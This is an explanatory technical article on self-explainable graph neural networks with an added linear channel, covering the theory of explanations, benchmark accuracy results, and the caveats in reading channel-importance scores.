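# Self-explainable graph neural networks with a linear side channel, and how to read their channel importance

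## Graph networks that explain themselves, and the added linear channel

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies graphs by passing information between connected nodes. GNNs are a standard tool for data that form a network, such as the atoms in a molecule. Like other deep networks, a GNN does not give a readable account of how it reached its answer. A self-explainable GNN (SE-GNN) partly addresses this by first selecting a subgraph of its input and then predicting from that subgraph, which serves as the stated reason for the prediction. This works well for questions about parts, such as whether a molecule contains a certain ring, but rather badly for questions about totals, because no small part of a graph can show how many atoms the whole contains.

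To cover both kinds of question, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Dual-Channel GNN (DC-GNN), which runs a small linear model alongside an SE-GNN and joins their outputs. The component that joins them also gives each channel a score between 0 and 1, called its channel importance. Someone who wants to know whether a prediction came from a readable rule or from a neural network will probably look at that score first. How reliable the score is for this purpose depends on what each part of the model computes.

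### Graphs, node features and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of test problems for graph classifiers, encodes molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The simplest feature vector for an atom has one position per chemical element, with a 1 for the atom's own element and 0 everywhere else. If carbon and oxygen are the only elements, carbon atoms have the vector (1, 0) and oxygen atoms have (0, 1).

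Ethanol, without its hydrogen atoms, is the chain carbon–carbon–oxygen. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms in a different order, carbon–oxygen–carbon. The feature vectors sum to (2, 1) for both molecules, so a method that uses only this sum cannot tell them apart. The difference matters chemically because ethanol has a hydroxy group (an oxygen with a hydrogen attached, written -OH) and dimethyl ether does not. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) uses the hydroxy group as an example of a subgraph that bears on a label, because a molecule that contains it often dissolves in water.

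A GNN separates the two molecules by message passing. In each round, every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and computes a new vector from those and its own:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{update}\big(h_v^{(l)},\ \{h_u^{(l)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector of node $v$, and "update" is a small trained neural network. Replacing that network with plain addition is enough to show the effect. After one round, the three nodes of ethanol hold (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), for a total of (5, 2). The nodes of dimethyl ether hold (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), for a total of (4, 3). The totals now differ, although the atoms are the same, because each vector includes its neighbors' features. More rounds let information travel further. After the second round, the first carbon of ethanol holds (4, 1), where the 1 comes from an oxygen atom two bonds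 away.

Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, for example "soluble" or "not soluble". The GNN adds or averages the final node vectors into a single vector, and a last layer turns that vector into a label. In a real model the node vectors are much longer than two numbers (between 64 and 300 entries in the GNNs that Azzolin and colleagues trained), and each round applies a nonlinear function with learned weights, so nobody can tell from the numbers why the model chose a label.

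### Selecting a subgraph before predicting

One way to explain a GNN's prediction is to leave the model unchanged and search afterwards for the part of the graph that mattered. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), the dominant version of this approach searches for the small subgraph that is most informative about the trained model's prediction. Miao and colleagues object that the resulting explanation depends on accidental features of the trained model. In their experiments, explanation quality varied a great deal between models that had all reached good accuracy but had started training from different random seeds.

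An SE-GNN makes the selection a part of the model instead. It consists of an extractor $q$ and a classifier $f$, and its prediction for a graph $G$ is

$$g(G) = f(q(G)).$$

The extractor usually runs message passing over the full graph first. For each edge $(u,v)$, a small network then takes the vectors of the two end nodes and outputs a relevance score $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1. The edges that score above a threshold, or the $k$ highest-scoring edges, form the explanation subgraph $q(G)$. The classifier, usually also a GNN, predicts the label from this subgraph. For the solubility question, a good extractor would give ethanol's carbon–oxygen bond a score near 1 and its carbon–carbon bond a lower one.

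A hard cut between selected and discarded edges is difficult to train, so the scores stay continuous during training, and the classifier receives edges weighted or sampled by score. The formula holds exactly only once the scores have settled at their minimum or maximum values.

The training data normally include correct labels but not correct subgraphs, so the extractor learns from a loss that combines the classification error with a penalty on the scores. Without the penalty, the extractor could give every edge a score of 1, and the explanation would be the entire graph. If the penalty is too heavy, the subgraphs become very small and accuracy falls.

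Three SE-GNNs matter for what follows, and they differ in how they score edges and in what they penalise:

- GISST, from Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, computes each edge's score with a single shallow layer from the raw features of its two end nodes, and its penalties push the scores towards 0 or 1.
- GSAT, the model of Miao and colleagues, computes the scores after message passing and keeps each edge at random with probability $p_{uv}$ during training, while its penalty pulls every score towards a fixed baseline $r$.
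- SMGNN, which Azzolin and colleagues introduced, combines the extractor of GSAT with the penalties of GISST.

Because of its shallow layer, GISST must give two edges the same score if their end nodes have identical features, even when only one of the edges lies on a ring. Azzolin and colleagues left GISST out of all their results on synthetic data because it could not produce meaningful explanations for two of the three tasks.

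GSAT's baseline needs a little more explanation, since it changes what a low score means. If $p$ stands for the score of an edge, the penalty on that edge is

$$p\,(\ln p - \ln r) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-r)\big).$$

With $r = 0.7$, the penalty is 0 for an edge with a score of 0.7, about 0.36 for a score of 1, and about 1.20 for a score of 0, before the weighting that balances the penalty against the classification error. A score rises to 1 only where keeping the edge for certain improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Nothing pushes the remaining scores to 0, so an edge outside the explanation still reaches the classifier in about seven out of ten training passes.

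### Why the graph channel is still opaque

An explanation subgraph narrows down where to look, but it does not show how the classifier $f$ used its input, because $f$ is still a neural network.

Suppose an SE-GNN labels a molecule as harmful and highlights a ring of six carbon atoms. The classifier may have responded to the length of the ring, the presence of carbon, or the number of edges in the subgraph. These three rules would give the same output for this molecule but different outputs for others, and the highlighted ring doesn't show which one the classifier used. Similarly, the extractor's scores show which edges it picked but not why. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, that the subgraph can be unrelated to how the model inferred the label.

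Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes explaining a black box from using a model that people can understand in the first place. An SE-GNN falls between the two. Its explanation is a working part of the model rather than a later guess about it, but people cannot read its extractor or classifier. A linear model with a few weights needs no further explanation. For example, such a model might multiply the number of red nodes by 1 and the number of blue nodes by −1, and answer "yes" when the total is at least zero.

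### Adding the linear channel

A DC-GNN puts the two kinds of model side by side. The graph channel, which the original paper calls Topo, is an ordinary SE-GNN such as GSAT. The linear channel, called Rule in the paper, adds up the feature vectors of all nodes, multiplies the sum by a set of learned weights and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1; it never receives the edges, so ethanol and dimethyl ether are the same input to it. A combining function takes the outputs of both channels and produces the final prediction,

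$$g(G) = \mathrm{aggr}(g_1(G), g_2(G)),$$

where $g_1$ is the graph channel, $g_2$ the linear channel and "aggr" the combining function. In the main design the combining function is itself a small neural network, and it derives the channel importance scores, which sum to 1, from the size of its own weights. Azzolin and colleagues allow any interpretable model in the place of the linear one and chose a sparse linear model as a simple first case.

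Each channel first learns to predict the label independently during a short warm-up. The whole model then trains together, and this joint training, rather than the designer, determines how much the model relies on each channel. This is convenient when nobody knows in advance whether a task depends on structure or on totals. However, the user has to find out afterwards how much the model relies on each channel, and the importance scores are the obvious place to look.

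### Three tasks with an intended answer

On a real dataset, it is hard to say which channel a model should rely on, so it is hard to judge whether a score of 0.9 for one channel is correct. Azzolin and colleagues therefore tested their models on three synthetic tasks, where the rule behind the labels is known.

**RedBlueNodes** consists of random graphs with 10 to 100 nodes, each red or blue. The label is positive if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The linear channel should matter here and the graph channel should not, because summing the node features gives the two counts, and a weight of 1 for red and −1 for blue solves the task. A subgraph is a poor explanation of the label, since in a graph with 30 red and 29 blue nodes, no small part shows that red is in the majority. Message passing followed by a sum can also count colours, and plain GSAT, which has no linear channel,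 reached 99% accuracy. The advantage of the linear channel is that it solves the task with a rule a person can read.

In **TopoFeature**, each node is red or uncoloured, and some graphs have a cycle attached to a random base. The label is positive only if the graph contains the cycle and at least two red nodes. Both channels should matter. The linear channel can count red nodes but can't solve the task alone, because the sum of node features doesn't show whether any nodes form a cycle. The graph channel is necessary because it can pick out the cycle as a subgraph. In principle it could also count the red nodes, so using the linear channel for that is sensible but not strictly necessary. The intended split is that the linear channel counts red nodes, the graph channel detects the cycle, and the combining function gives a positive output only when both conditions hold.

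**GOODMotif** comes from the benchmark of Gui and colleagues. Each graph joins a base, such as a wheel, tree or ladder, to one of three small motifs: a house (a square with a triangle on top), a cycle of five nodes, or a shape called a crane. The motif alone determines which of the three classes the graph belongs to. Only the graph channel should matter, because the motifs differ in how their nodes connect and the linear channel discards all connections. For example, a house and a five-node cycle have the same number of nodes, so if all nodes carry the same features, swapping one for the other on the same base leaves the linear channel's input unchanged.

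In each case, "ought" describes the task and the intention behind it. A trained network may reach the right labels another way, and the graph channel can do this on RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature.

On RedBlueNodes, a DC-GNN with GSAT as its graph channel gave the linear channel an importance of 0.98 and the graph channel 0.02, averaged over ten training runs. This is expected, because the linear channel contains a readable rule that fits the task. However, these scores describe the weights of the combining function, not how the model reached its decision on a particular graph. The graph channel learned from the same labels and may well contribute its own prediction, so an importance of 0.98 may not be enough to conclude that the linear rule made the decision.

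## Deciding whether a task needs a linear channel

A linear channel is worth adding when a label depends on something that isn't visible in any small part of the graph. To identify these labels, Azzolin and colleagues first established what kind of subgraph SE-GNN training favours, then compared it with stricter definitions of an explanation.

### The subgraph that training favours

They called it a *trivial explanation*. In the published version of the paper, Azzolin and colleagues use the name *minimal explanation* for the same thing. A subgraph $R$ of a graph $G$ is a trivial explanation of the prediction $g(G)$ if

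- $g(R) = g(G)$, so the model gives the subgraph the same label as the whole graph, and
- no smaller subgraph of $G$ gets that label.

A graph can have several trivial explanations of equal size.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that an SE-GNN such as GISST or GSAT reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when its explanation subgraphs are trivial explanations. They assume that the classifier $f$ correctly labels any graph it receives, that the SE-GNN as a whole makes no mistakes, and that the extractor is "hard". A hard extractor scores every edge either 0 or 1 in GISST, and either the baseline $r$ or 1 in GSAT.

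The argument is short. If the model makes no mistakes, the classification error is already at its minimum and only the penalty on the scores can still fall. With hard scores, the penalties reduce to

$$\lambda\,\frac{|q(G)|}{|E|} \quad \text{for GISST}, \qquad \lambda\,|q(G)|\,\ln\frac{1}{r} \quad \text{for GSAT},$$

where $|q(G)|$ is the number of selected edges, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Each additional edge raises the penalty, so the best choice is the smallest subgraph that keeps the correct label.

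The assumption about the classifier is stronger than it looks. In their 2026 paper on explanations that do not explain, Azzolin and colleagues dropped it and found a much worse solution with the same optimal loss. In their example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which label goes with which selected node. This model is always right and its explanations are tiny, but they omit every node that affected the answer. The theorem on trivial explanations therefore describes a good case but doesn't guarantee it, and users have particular reason to be careful when the task is to count.

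### Two classifiers on a triangle

Even in the good case, a trivial explanation can leave out a lot. Consider a triangle with nodes A, B and C, and two classifiers that Azzolin and colleagues wrote as logical formulas, with $E(x,y)$ for "an edge joins $x$ and $y$":

- "some edge exists": $\exists x\, \exists y.\, E(x,y)$
- "every node has an edge": $\forall x\, \exists y.\, E(x,y)$

Both classifiers label the triangle positive. They also give a positive label to the subgraph containing only edge AB and its two end nodes, because it has an edge and each of its nodes is on one. They label a single node negative. So each of the three edges is a trivial explanation for either classifier's prediction.

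The same happens on every graph where the two classifiers agree. If both labels are positive, the trivial explanations are the single edges, and if both are negative, they are the single nodes. Someone who collected the explanations for all of these graphs could not tell which classifier produced them.

Negative predictions can also have odd explanations. If we remove two edges from the triangle so that only AB remains, "every node has an edge" becomes false because C has none, and a user would expect the explanation to be C. But the subgraph containing only A also has a node with no edge, so A is as valid a trivial explanation as C.

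A *prime implicant* explanation, a term from logic, avoids this ambiguity by taking the rest of the graph into account. A subgraph $R$ is a prime implicant explanation if every subgraph of $G$ that contains $R$ gets the same prediction as $G$, and no smaller part of $R$ has this property.

For "some edge exists", each single edge of the triangle passes the test. For "every node has an edge", a single edge such as AB fails, because adding node C without its edges leaves C isolated. AB and BC together pass, because they touch all three nodes and adding CA isolates none of them. The prime implicants are therefore the three single edges for the first classifier and the three pairs of edges for the second, so they distinguish the two classifiers.

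Training a model to produce prime implicants instead would be difficult. In general, checking one means running the classifier on every subgraph that contains it. A triangle has only 8 combinations of kept and deleted edges, but a graph with 30 edges has over a billion. A prime implicant may also be too large to read. For the rule "every node has an edge", it must touch every node, so in a graph with 30 nodes it has at least 15 edges.

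### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

Another way to judge an explanation is to change parts of the graph and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation is *sufficient* if changes outside it leave the prediction alone, and *necessary* if changes inside it alter the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues measure the two with

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\big),$$

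$$\mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\big).$$

Here $\Delta(G,G')$ is 1 if the changed graph $G'$ gets a different label from $G$, and 0 otherwise. Sampling from $p_R$ randomly changes everything outside $R$, and sampling from $p_C$ randomly changes $R$ itself. The degree of *faithfulness* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2\,\mathrm{Suf}\,\mathrm{Nec}/(\mathrm{Suf}+\mathrm{Nec})$, which is 0 whenever either score is 0.

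The sufficiency and necessity scores can be used to compare explanations, but not as percentages, because neither covers the full range from 0 to 1. Sufficiency runs from about 0.37 (every change alters the label) to 1 (no change does). Azzolin and colleagues describe the top necessity score as 1, but the formula as printed cannot exceed $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63.

The triangle is small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that each random change deletes every edge it is allowed to touch with probability 1/2 and leaves all nodes in place:

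| Classifier | Explanation | Suf | Nec | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some edge exists | one edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some edge exists | all three edges | 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Every node has an edge | one edge | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Every node has an edge | two edges | 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The zero in the top row is surprising because the edge AB is both a trivial explanation and a prime implicant of "some edge exists". Deleting AB leaves BC and CA in place, so the graph still has an edge and the label never changes. The expected value of $\Delta$ is therefore 0, and $\mathrm{Nec} = 1 - e^0 = 0$.

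Azzolin and colleagues proved that an explanation reaches maximum sufficiency if and only if it contains a prime implicant, and that it has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. For "some edge exists", the only explanation that overlaps with all of them is the complete set of edges. AB has zero necessity because the graph contains two other equally good reasons for the same label. It would be harsh to call AB a bad explanation, since a person may be content with one reason.

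### Motifs, counts and comparisons

For a large family of tasks, trivial explanations are as good as prime implicants. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the two match on positive graphs whenever the classifier is purely existential, meaning that its formula only requires certain nodes to exist and be related in a certain way. Examples include "the graph contains a node with three neighbours" and the presence of a particular ring or any other fixed motif. The proof relies on the fact that adding the rest of the graph to a motif cannot remove the motif's nodes.

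The theorem covers only positive graphs. If a molecule has no ring, any single atom is a trivial explanation for the negative label and gives a chemist no useful information.

A linear rule is more useful when the task compares counts. In the earlier RedBlueNodes graph with 30 red and 29 blue nodes, ignoring edges, a single red node is a trivial explanation because it gets the positive label on its own (one is more than zero). This explanation is too small to be informative, since it would also work for any other graph with a red majority. A prime implicant must keep the positive label when all 29 blue nodes are added back, so it needs 29 red nodes, which is nearly half the graph. The linear rule "at least as many red nodes as blue ones" is easier to read than either explanation, and it is the same for every graph.

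A task suits the graph channel if a small part of the graph is enough to determine the label, whatever the rest looks like. If more nodes could still change the label, and only their number and type matter, the task suits the linear channel.

Two kinds of task do not fit the simple division between motifs and counts:

- **Small minimum counts.** "At least two red nodes" is a count, but it is also existential, because two red nodes prove it, so a subgraph can explain it too. The linear channel becomes more convenient as the minimum rises. "At most twelve atoms" is not existential, since no selection of atoms can prove that there isn't a thirteenth.
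- **Global properties of the edges.** "Every node has an edge" is not a motif task, but a linear channel is no help either, because it never receives the edges. Adding up node features covers only some of the tasks that subgraphs explain badly.

### Accuracy with and without the linear channel

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether a readable rule makes the model worse, using the three synthetic tasks and five real datasets. AIDS contains chemical compounds labeled by activity against HIV, MUTAG contains molecules that may cause mutations, and BBBP contains compounds labeled by whether they can cross the blood–brain barrier. Graph-SST2 represents sentences as graphs of words, and the task is to predict whether the sentiment is positive. MNIST75sp represents images of handwritten digits as graphs of small image regions.

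In the table below, the number before each arrow is the score of the SE-GNN alone, and the number after it is the score of a DC-GNN that uses that SE-GNN as its graph channel. GIN is an ordinary GNN without an extractor. All scores are percentages averaged over ten seeds, and ± gives the spread between seeds. The metric is accuracy except for AIDS, which uses F1 (lowered by both missed positives and false alarms), and BBBP, which uses AUC (50 for guessing, 100 for a perfect ranking).

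| Dataset | GIN | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 ± 1 | – | 99 ± 1 → 100 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 → 100 ± 0 |
| TopoFeature | 96 ± 2 | – | 99 ± 1 → 100 ± 0 | 95 ± 1 → 100 ± 0 |
| GOODMotif | 93 ± 0 | – | 93 ± 0 → 93 ± 1 | 93 ± 1 → 93 ± 0 |
| AIDS | 96 ± 2 | 97 ± 2 → 99 ± 2 | 97 ± 2 → 99 ± 3 | 97 ± 2 → 99 ± 1 |
| MUTAG | 81 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 → 79 ± 2 | 79 ± 2 → 79 ± 2 | 79 ± 2 → 80 ± 2 |
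| BBBP | 68 ± 3 | 66 ± 3 → 65 ± 2 | 66 ± 2 → 65 ± 3 | 66 ± 3 → 65 ± 5 |
| Graph-SST2 | 88 ± 1 | 85 ± 1 → 87 ± 2 | 86 ± 2 → 87 ± 2 | 86 ± 1 → 87 ± 1 |
| MNIST75sp | 92 ± 1 | 91 ± 1 → 91 ± 1 | 94 ± 1 → 94 ± 2 | 92 ± 1 → 93 ± 1 |

The only sizeable gain is SMGNN's rise from 95 to 100 on TopoFeature, the task that combines a motif with a count. On the real datasets, no change exceeds two points, and in all fifteen comparisons the ranges with and without the linear channel overlap.

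Azzolin and colleagues say that DC-GNNs consistently do better on AIDS and Graph-SST2, the two datasets where most of the trained models relied on the linear channel. The mean scores rise for all three SE-GNNs on both datasets. An average over ten seeds varies less than a single run, so a small gain can be real even if the ranges overlap. But for someone who trains one model, the choice of seed will probably matter about as much as the second channel. By the same standard, the one-point drop on BBBP is not a concern.

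A further experiment on AIDS produced a much larger gap, but under unusual conditions. Azzolin and colleagues gave every node an extra feature with the value 1, so that the linear channel could read off the number of nodes, and then forced both channels to use very few weights. The F1 scores of the plain SE-GNNs fell to between 68 and 70, with spreads of 6, while the DC-GNNs stayed at 99 ± 2. The averages exclude the one or two seeds per model in which the linear channel was not the main one. The result shows that the node count can be enough to solve the task when the neural network is heavily constrained. The same SE-GNNs reach 97 without the constraints, so the experiment is not evidence of a 30-point gain in normal use.

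### Accuracy on shifted test data

The second channel makes a bigger difference when the test graphs differ from the training graphs. RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature each have two shifted test sets, OOD1 and OOD2 (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). In OOD1, the graphs have up to 250 nodes, compared with at most 100 in training for RedBlueNodes and 80 for TopoFeature. In OOD2, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a random edge, whereas in the training graphs new nodes attach mostly to well-connected ones, so a few nodes have many neighbours. Both shifted test sets of GOODMotif keep the motifs but change the bases.

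| Test set | GIN | GSAT | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes OOD1 | 94 ± 1 | 98 ± 1 → 100 ± 0 | 97 ± 1 → 99 ± 1 |
| RedBlueNodes OOD2 | 87 ± 5 | 98 ± 1 → 100 ± 0 | 85 ± 5 → 100 ± 0 |
| TopoFeature OOD1 | 61 ± 6 | 81 ± 8 → 87 ± 13 | 55 ± 2 → 93 ± 6 |
| TopoFeature OOD2 | 61 ± 4 | 87 ± 4 → 86 ± 12 | 75 ± 3 → 98 ± 1 |
| GOODMotif OOD1 | 63 ± 13 | 67 ± 12 → 72 ± 13 | 65 ± 6 → 82 ± 8 |
| GOODMotif OOD2 | 64 ± 3 | 57 ± 4 → 49 ± 5 | 62 ± 6 → 43 ± 4 |

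On larger TopoFeature graphs, plain SMGNN drops to 55%, which is close to guessing, while the DC-GNN built on it reaches 93%. On the two OOD2 sets with a count in the label, adding the linear channel raises SMGNN from 75% to 98% on TopoFeature and from 85% to 100% on RedBlueNodes. All three differences are far larger than the spreads. They make sense if the linear channel does the counting, because "at least two red nodes" means the same in a graph of any size or shape.

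The results for GSAT are less impressive. Its two-point gains on RedBlueNodes are just outside the spreads, but there was little room to improve. On TopoFeature, the changes from 81 to 87 and from 87 to 86 are both well within the spreads. The spreads also grew, to 13 and 12 points, so some of the ten trained models did much worse than the average.

On GOODMotif, where a linear channel is not useful, adding one raised SMGNN's accuracy by 17 points on one shifted set and lowered it by 19 on the other. Both changes exceed the spreads. The drop left SMGNN at 43% on a three-class task, where guessing would give about 33%. GSAT fell from 57% to 49% on the same set, which is just inside the spreads. Azzolin and colleagues attribute these swings to the general instability of models not specially trained for shifted data, which is plausible, though they did not test it separately. The linear channel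 brought no gain on ordinary test graphs and an unpredictable change on unfamiliar ones, which is a good reason to leave it out for a pure motif task.

### Why GNNs use edges that they should ignore

A GNN can count, but training does not reliably lead it to do so. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, trained the same GNN twice on the same data, once with the edges and once without. In their synthetic task, the edges are random and the label depends only on a weighted sum of the node features, which is what a linear channel computes. The GNN reached 94.5 ± 0.9% with the edges and 97.5 ± 0.7% without them.

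Each layer of the GNN has one set of weights for a node's own vector and another for the sum of its neighbours' vectors. After training, the neighbour weights were the larger of the two, although setting them to zero would have been enough to remove the edges' effect on the output.

For a GNN with a single linear layer, the reason is visible in the mathematics. Such a model scores a graph by

$$w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i \;+\; w_2 \cdot \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i,$$

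where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$ and $\deg(i)$ is its number of neighbours. The left-hand sum is an honest count. The right-hand sum counts each node once for every neighbour it has. Training by gradient descent leads to the solution with the smallest total weight, $\|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2$, that separates the classes, and this solution generally uses both sums.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that if all nodes in the training graphs have the same number of neighbours $r$, training ends with $w_2 = r\,w_1$. The contribution of a node with $d$ neighbours is then multiplied by $1 + rd$. This does no harm on the training graphs, where every node has the same multiplier, but it can reverse the model's prediction on other graphs.

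Suppose a model learned to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes on graphs where every node has five neighbours, and is then given a star with a red centre joined to one red and four blue nodes. Blue has the majority, by four to two. But the model counts the centre $1 + 5 \cdot 5 = 26$ times and each outer node $1 + 5 \cdot 1 = 6$ times, so red wins by 32 to 24. In experiments, a GNN trained on graphs with five neighbours per node still scored 100% when every node had 10 or 15 neighbours, but only 75.9 ± 1.1% on stars.

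They also proved that more training data does not always solve the problem. For some pairs of training and test distributions, a linear GNN misclassifies at least 25% of the test graphs even after training on unlimited data, although the label never depends on the edges. SMGNN's drop to 85% on RedBlueNodes OOD2 looks like a milder form of the same problem, since only the pattern of edges changed there. Such a change cannot affect a linear channel, because it does not use the edges.

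Results on real data are mixed. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared four types of GNN with DeepSets, a neural network that receives the node features but no edges, on 11 datasets. DeepSets had the highest average on three of them, all from biochemistry: Proteins, Enzymes and D&D. Its lead over the best GNN was at most about three points, and the spreads overlap. It did worse than all four GNNs on five datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. On mol-hiv, another set of molecules, labelled by activity against HIV, it scored 69.5, while the GNNs scored between 77.0 and 80.5. The remaining three datasets had no clear winner.

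Even if DeepSets beats the GNNs, the edges may still carry information. On Proteins, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added extra edges, marked as such, to make the number of neighbours more even across nodes, and all four GNNs then scored higher than DeepSets. The graph structure was therefore useful, but the GNNs had failed to exploit it before the change.

### A plain linear model as the first baseline

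These results suggest training a linear model on its own before building a two-channel model. This means fitting a logistic regression to the summed node features of each graph, using several seeds and the same data splits as for the GNN, which takes minutes. Azzolin and colleagues include GIN and plain SE-GNNs in their comparisons but no linear model trained alone, so their results do not show whether AIDS or Graph-SST2 needed a graph channel.

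Several later works recommend similar checks. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) argues that every graph benchmark should report well-tuned baselines that use only the set of node features. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) recommends message passing only where evidence shows that structure improves predictions. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) says that a complex graph model should do at least as well as XGBoost, a method based on many small decision trees, given aggregated features.

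How the linear model performs bears directly on the design:

- **It matches the best GNN.** The linear model is enough. A DC-GNN would add an opaque channel without a clear benefit.
- **It does little better than guessing, and XGBoost on the same sums does no better.** The totals probably carry little information about the label. If an SE-GNN does well, the task is likely to depend on structure, and the graph channel can work alone.
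- **It fails, but XGBoost on the same sums does well.** The totals matter, but not in a way that a weighted sum can express. "Exactly two red nodes" is an example. A different interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, would suit the side channel better.
- **It does clearly better than guessing but worse than a GNN.** This is the case for which a DC-GNN makes the most sense, because both the totals and the structure may contribute.

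In the last outcome, the GNN may be ahead only because it is a more flexible model. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, offer a way to check this with RINGS, a framework that changes the dataset rather than the model. It replaces the edges of every graph with no edges, all possible edges or random ones, and separately replaces the node features with empty features, random features or features that only identify each node. It then retunes and retrains the GNN on each version, over many seeds, and tests whether the distribution of scores differs from the original. If random edges work as well as the real ones, the real edges probably contain nothing useful that the features lack. Coupette and colleagues point out that the result still depends partly on what the GNN is able to learn, as the Proteins example illustrates, and that the retraining takes a lot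 of compute.

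## Building the two channels and reading the linear one's rule

Turning an existing SE-GNN into a DC-GNN takes little extra code. Azzolin and colleagues kept each SE-GNN's architecture unchanged so they could compare the model directly with its two-channel version.

### The graph channel

In GSAT and SMGNN, the extractor and the classifier normally share three message-passing layers (five for BBBP). After the last layer, the classifier merges all node vectors into one. On most datasets, Azzolin and colleagues used a weighted sum in which a node's weight is the average score of its edges. A node whose edges all score close to 0 then adds almost nothing, so the prediction depends more on the explanation subgraph. On GOODMotif, BBBP and Graph-SST2, they used a plain average instead, to match the results of earlier papers.

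The weighted sum also lets the graph channel count nodes. If every edge in a graph has a score of 0.3, each node contributes 0.3 times its vector, and the total still grows with the number of red and blue nodes. Something close to this happened when plain GSAT learned RedBlueNodes. Most edges had scores near 0.3, the baseline for that task, so the scores didn't single out any part of the graph, yet the model was right 99% of the time.

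### The linear channel

The linear channel computes

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in G} x_u + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $W$ contains the learned weights, and $b$ is a learned constant called the bias. The paper's main definition leaves out $b$, but the appendix includes it and lists its value for several trained models.

The omitted bias matters because, without it, doubling every count in a graph would double the weighted total and leave its sign unchanged. The channel could still learn "at least as many red nodes as blue ones", but not "at least two red nodes" or any other rule that compares a count with a fixed number.

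For the same reason, the channel sums the feature vectors instead of averaging them. An average would turn counts into proportions, so 2 red nodes out of 10 and 20 out of 100 would look the same. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, which the graph channel also uses and the combining function takes as input.

Each channel has one output per class, except in two-class tasks, where a single output is enough and a value of at least 0.5 means "positive". GOODMotif has three classes, so the two channels pass six numbers to the combining function. With more than two classes, each class has its own row of weights and bias, and therefore its own rule. The sigmoid acts on each output separately, so a graph may satisfy the linear rules of two classes at once, or of none, and the combining function has to resolve such cases.

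### Information that the linear channel loses

The linear channel never receives the edges, and summing the features over the nodes also discards which features belong to the same node. Suppose the features record whether an atom is carbon, whether it is oxygen and whether it carries a charge. A charged carbon and a neutral oxygen give the sum (1, 1, 1), and so do a neutral carbon and a charged oxygen. The channel can therefore count carbon atoms and charged atoms, but it can't count charged carbon atoms unless someone adds a feature for them.

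A weighted sum also cannot express interactions between totals, such as the rule "at least one red node and at least one blue node". Under this rule, the model must reject every graph that has only red nodes, however many, so the weight for red cannot be positive. For the same reason, the weight for blue cannot be positive either. Adding a blue node to a rejected red graph then can never change the answer to yes, even though the rule requires it.

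The graph channel has no matching restriction, because it receives the edges as well as every node feature the linear channel receives. The design lets the linear channel handle totals and the graph channel handle structure, but nothing enforces that division. Training may produce it, or the graph channel may learn to handle both.

### Separate training, then joint training

In the warm-up, Azzolin and colleagues trained each channel on its own for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained the whole model on its final prediction alone, up to a total of 100 epochs, or 200 for Graph-SST2.

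The warm-up gives the combining function two useful inputs to start with. If both channels were still untrained at that point, the function could come to depend on whichever improved first. A warm-up of the same length for both does not make them equally good, and a small linear model may well converge faster than a GNN.

Joint training then lets the channels specialise. On TopoFeature, the label depends partly on a cycle, so no rule about totals can predict it. During the warm-up, the linear channel can therefore only learn the best approximation. Once the combining function is in place, the linear channel can detect "at least two red nodes" while the graph channel detects the cycle.

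This freedom makes the linear rule harder to interpret. After joint training, the rule describes the output of one channel, and only the combining function determines how that output affects the prediction. The training objective doesn't require a high linear output to favour the positive class, so it is worth checking on a few graphs whether it does.

Joint training can also leave a channel behind. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error and $g$ the final prediction, the error changes the linear weights through

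$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{aggr}}{\partial g_2}\cdot\frac{\partial g_2}{\partial W}.$$

The middle factor measures how strongly the combining function responds to the linear channel. If it is close to zero, classification errors barely correct the linear weights, while the penalty on large weights keeps shrinking them. The weights of an unused linear channel may therefore look like a rule without influencing the prediction. It makes sense to check that the model uses the linear channel before interpreting its weights.

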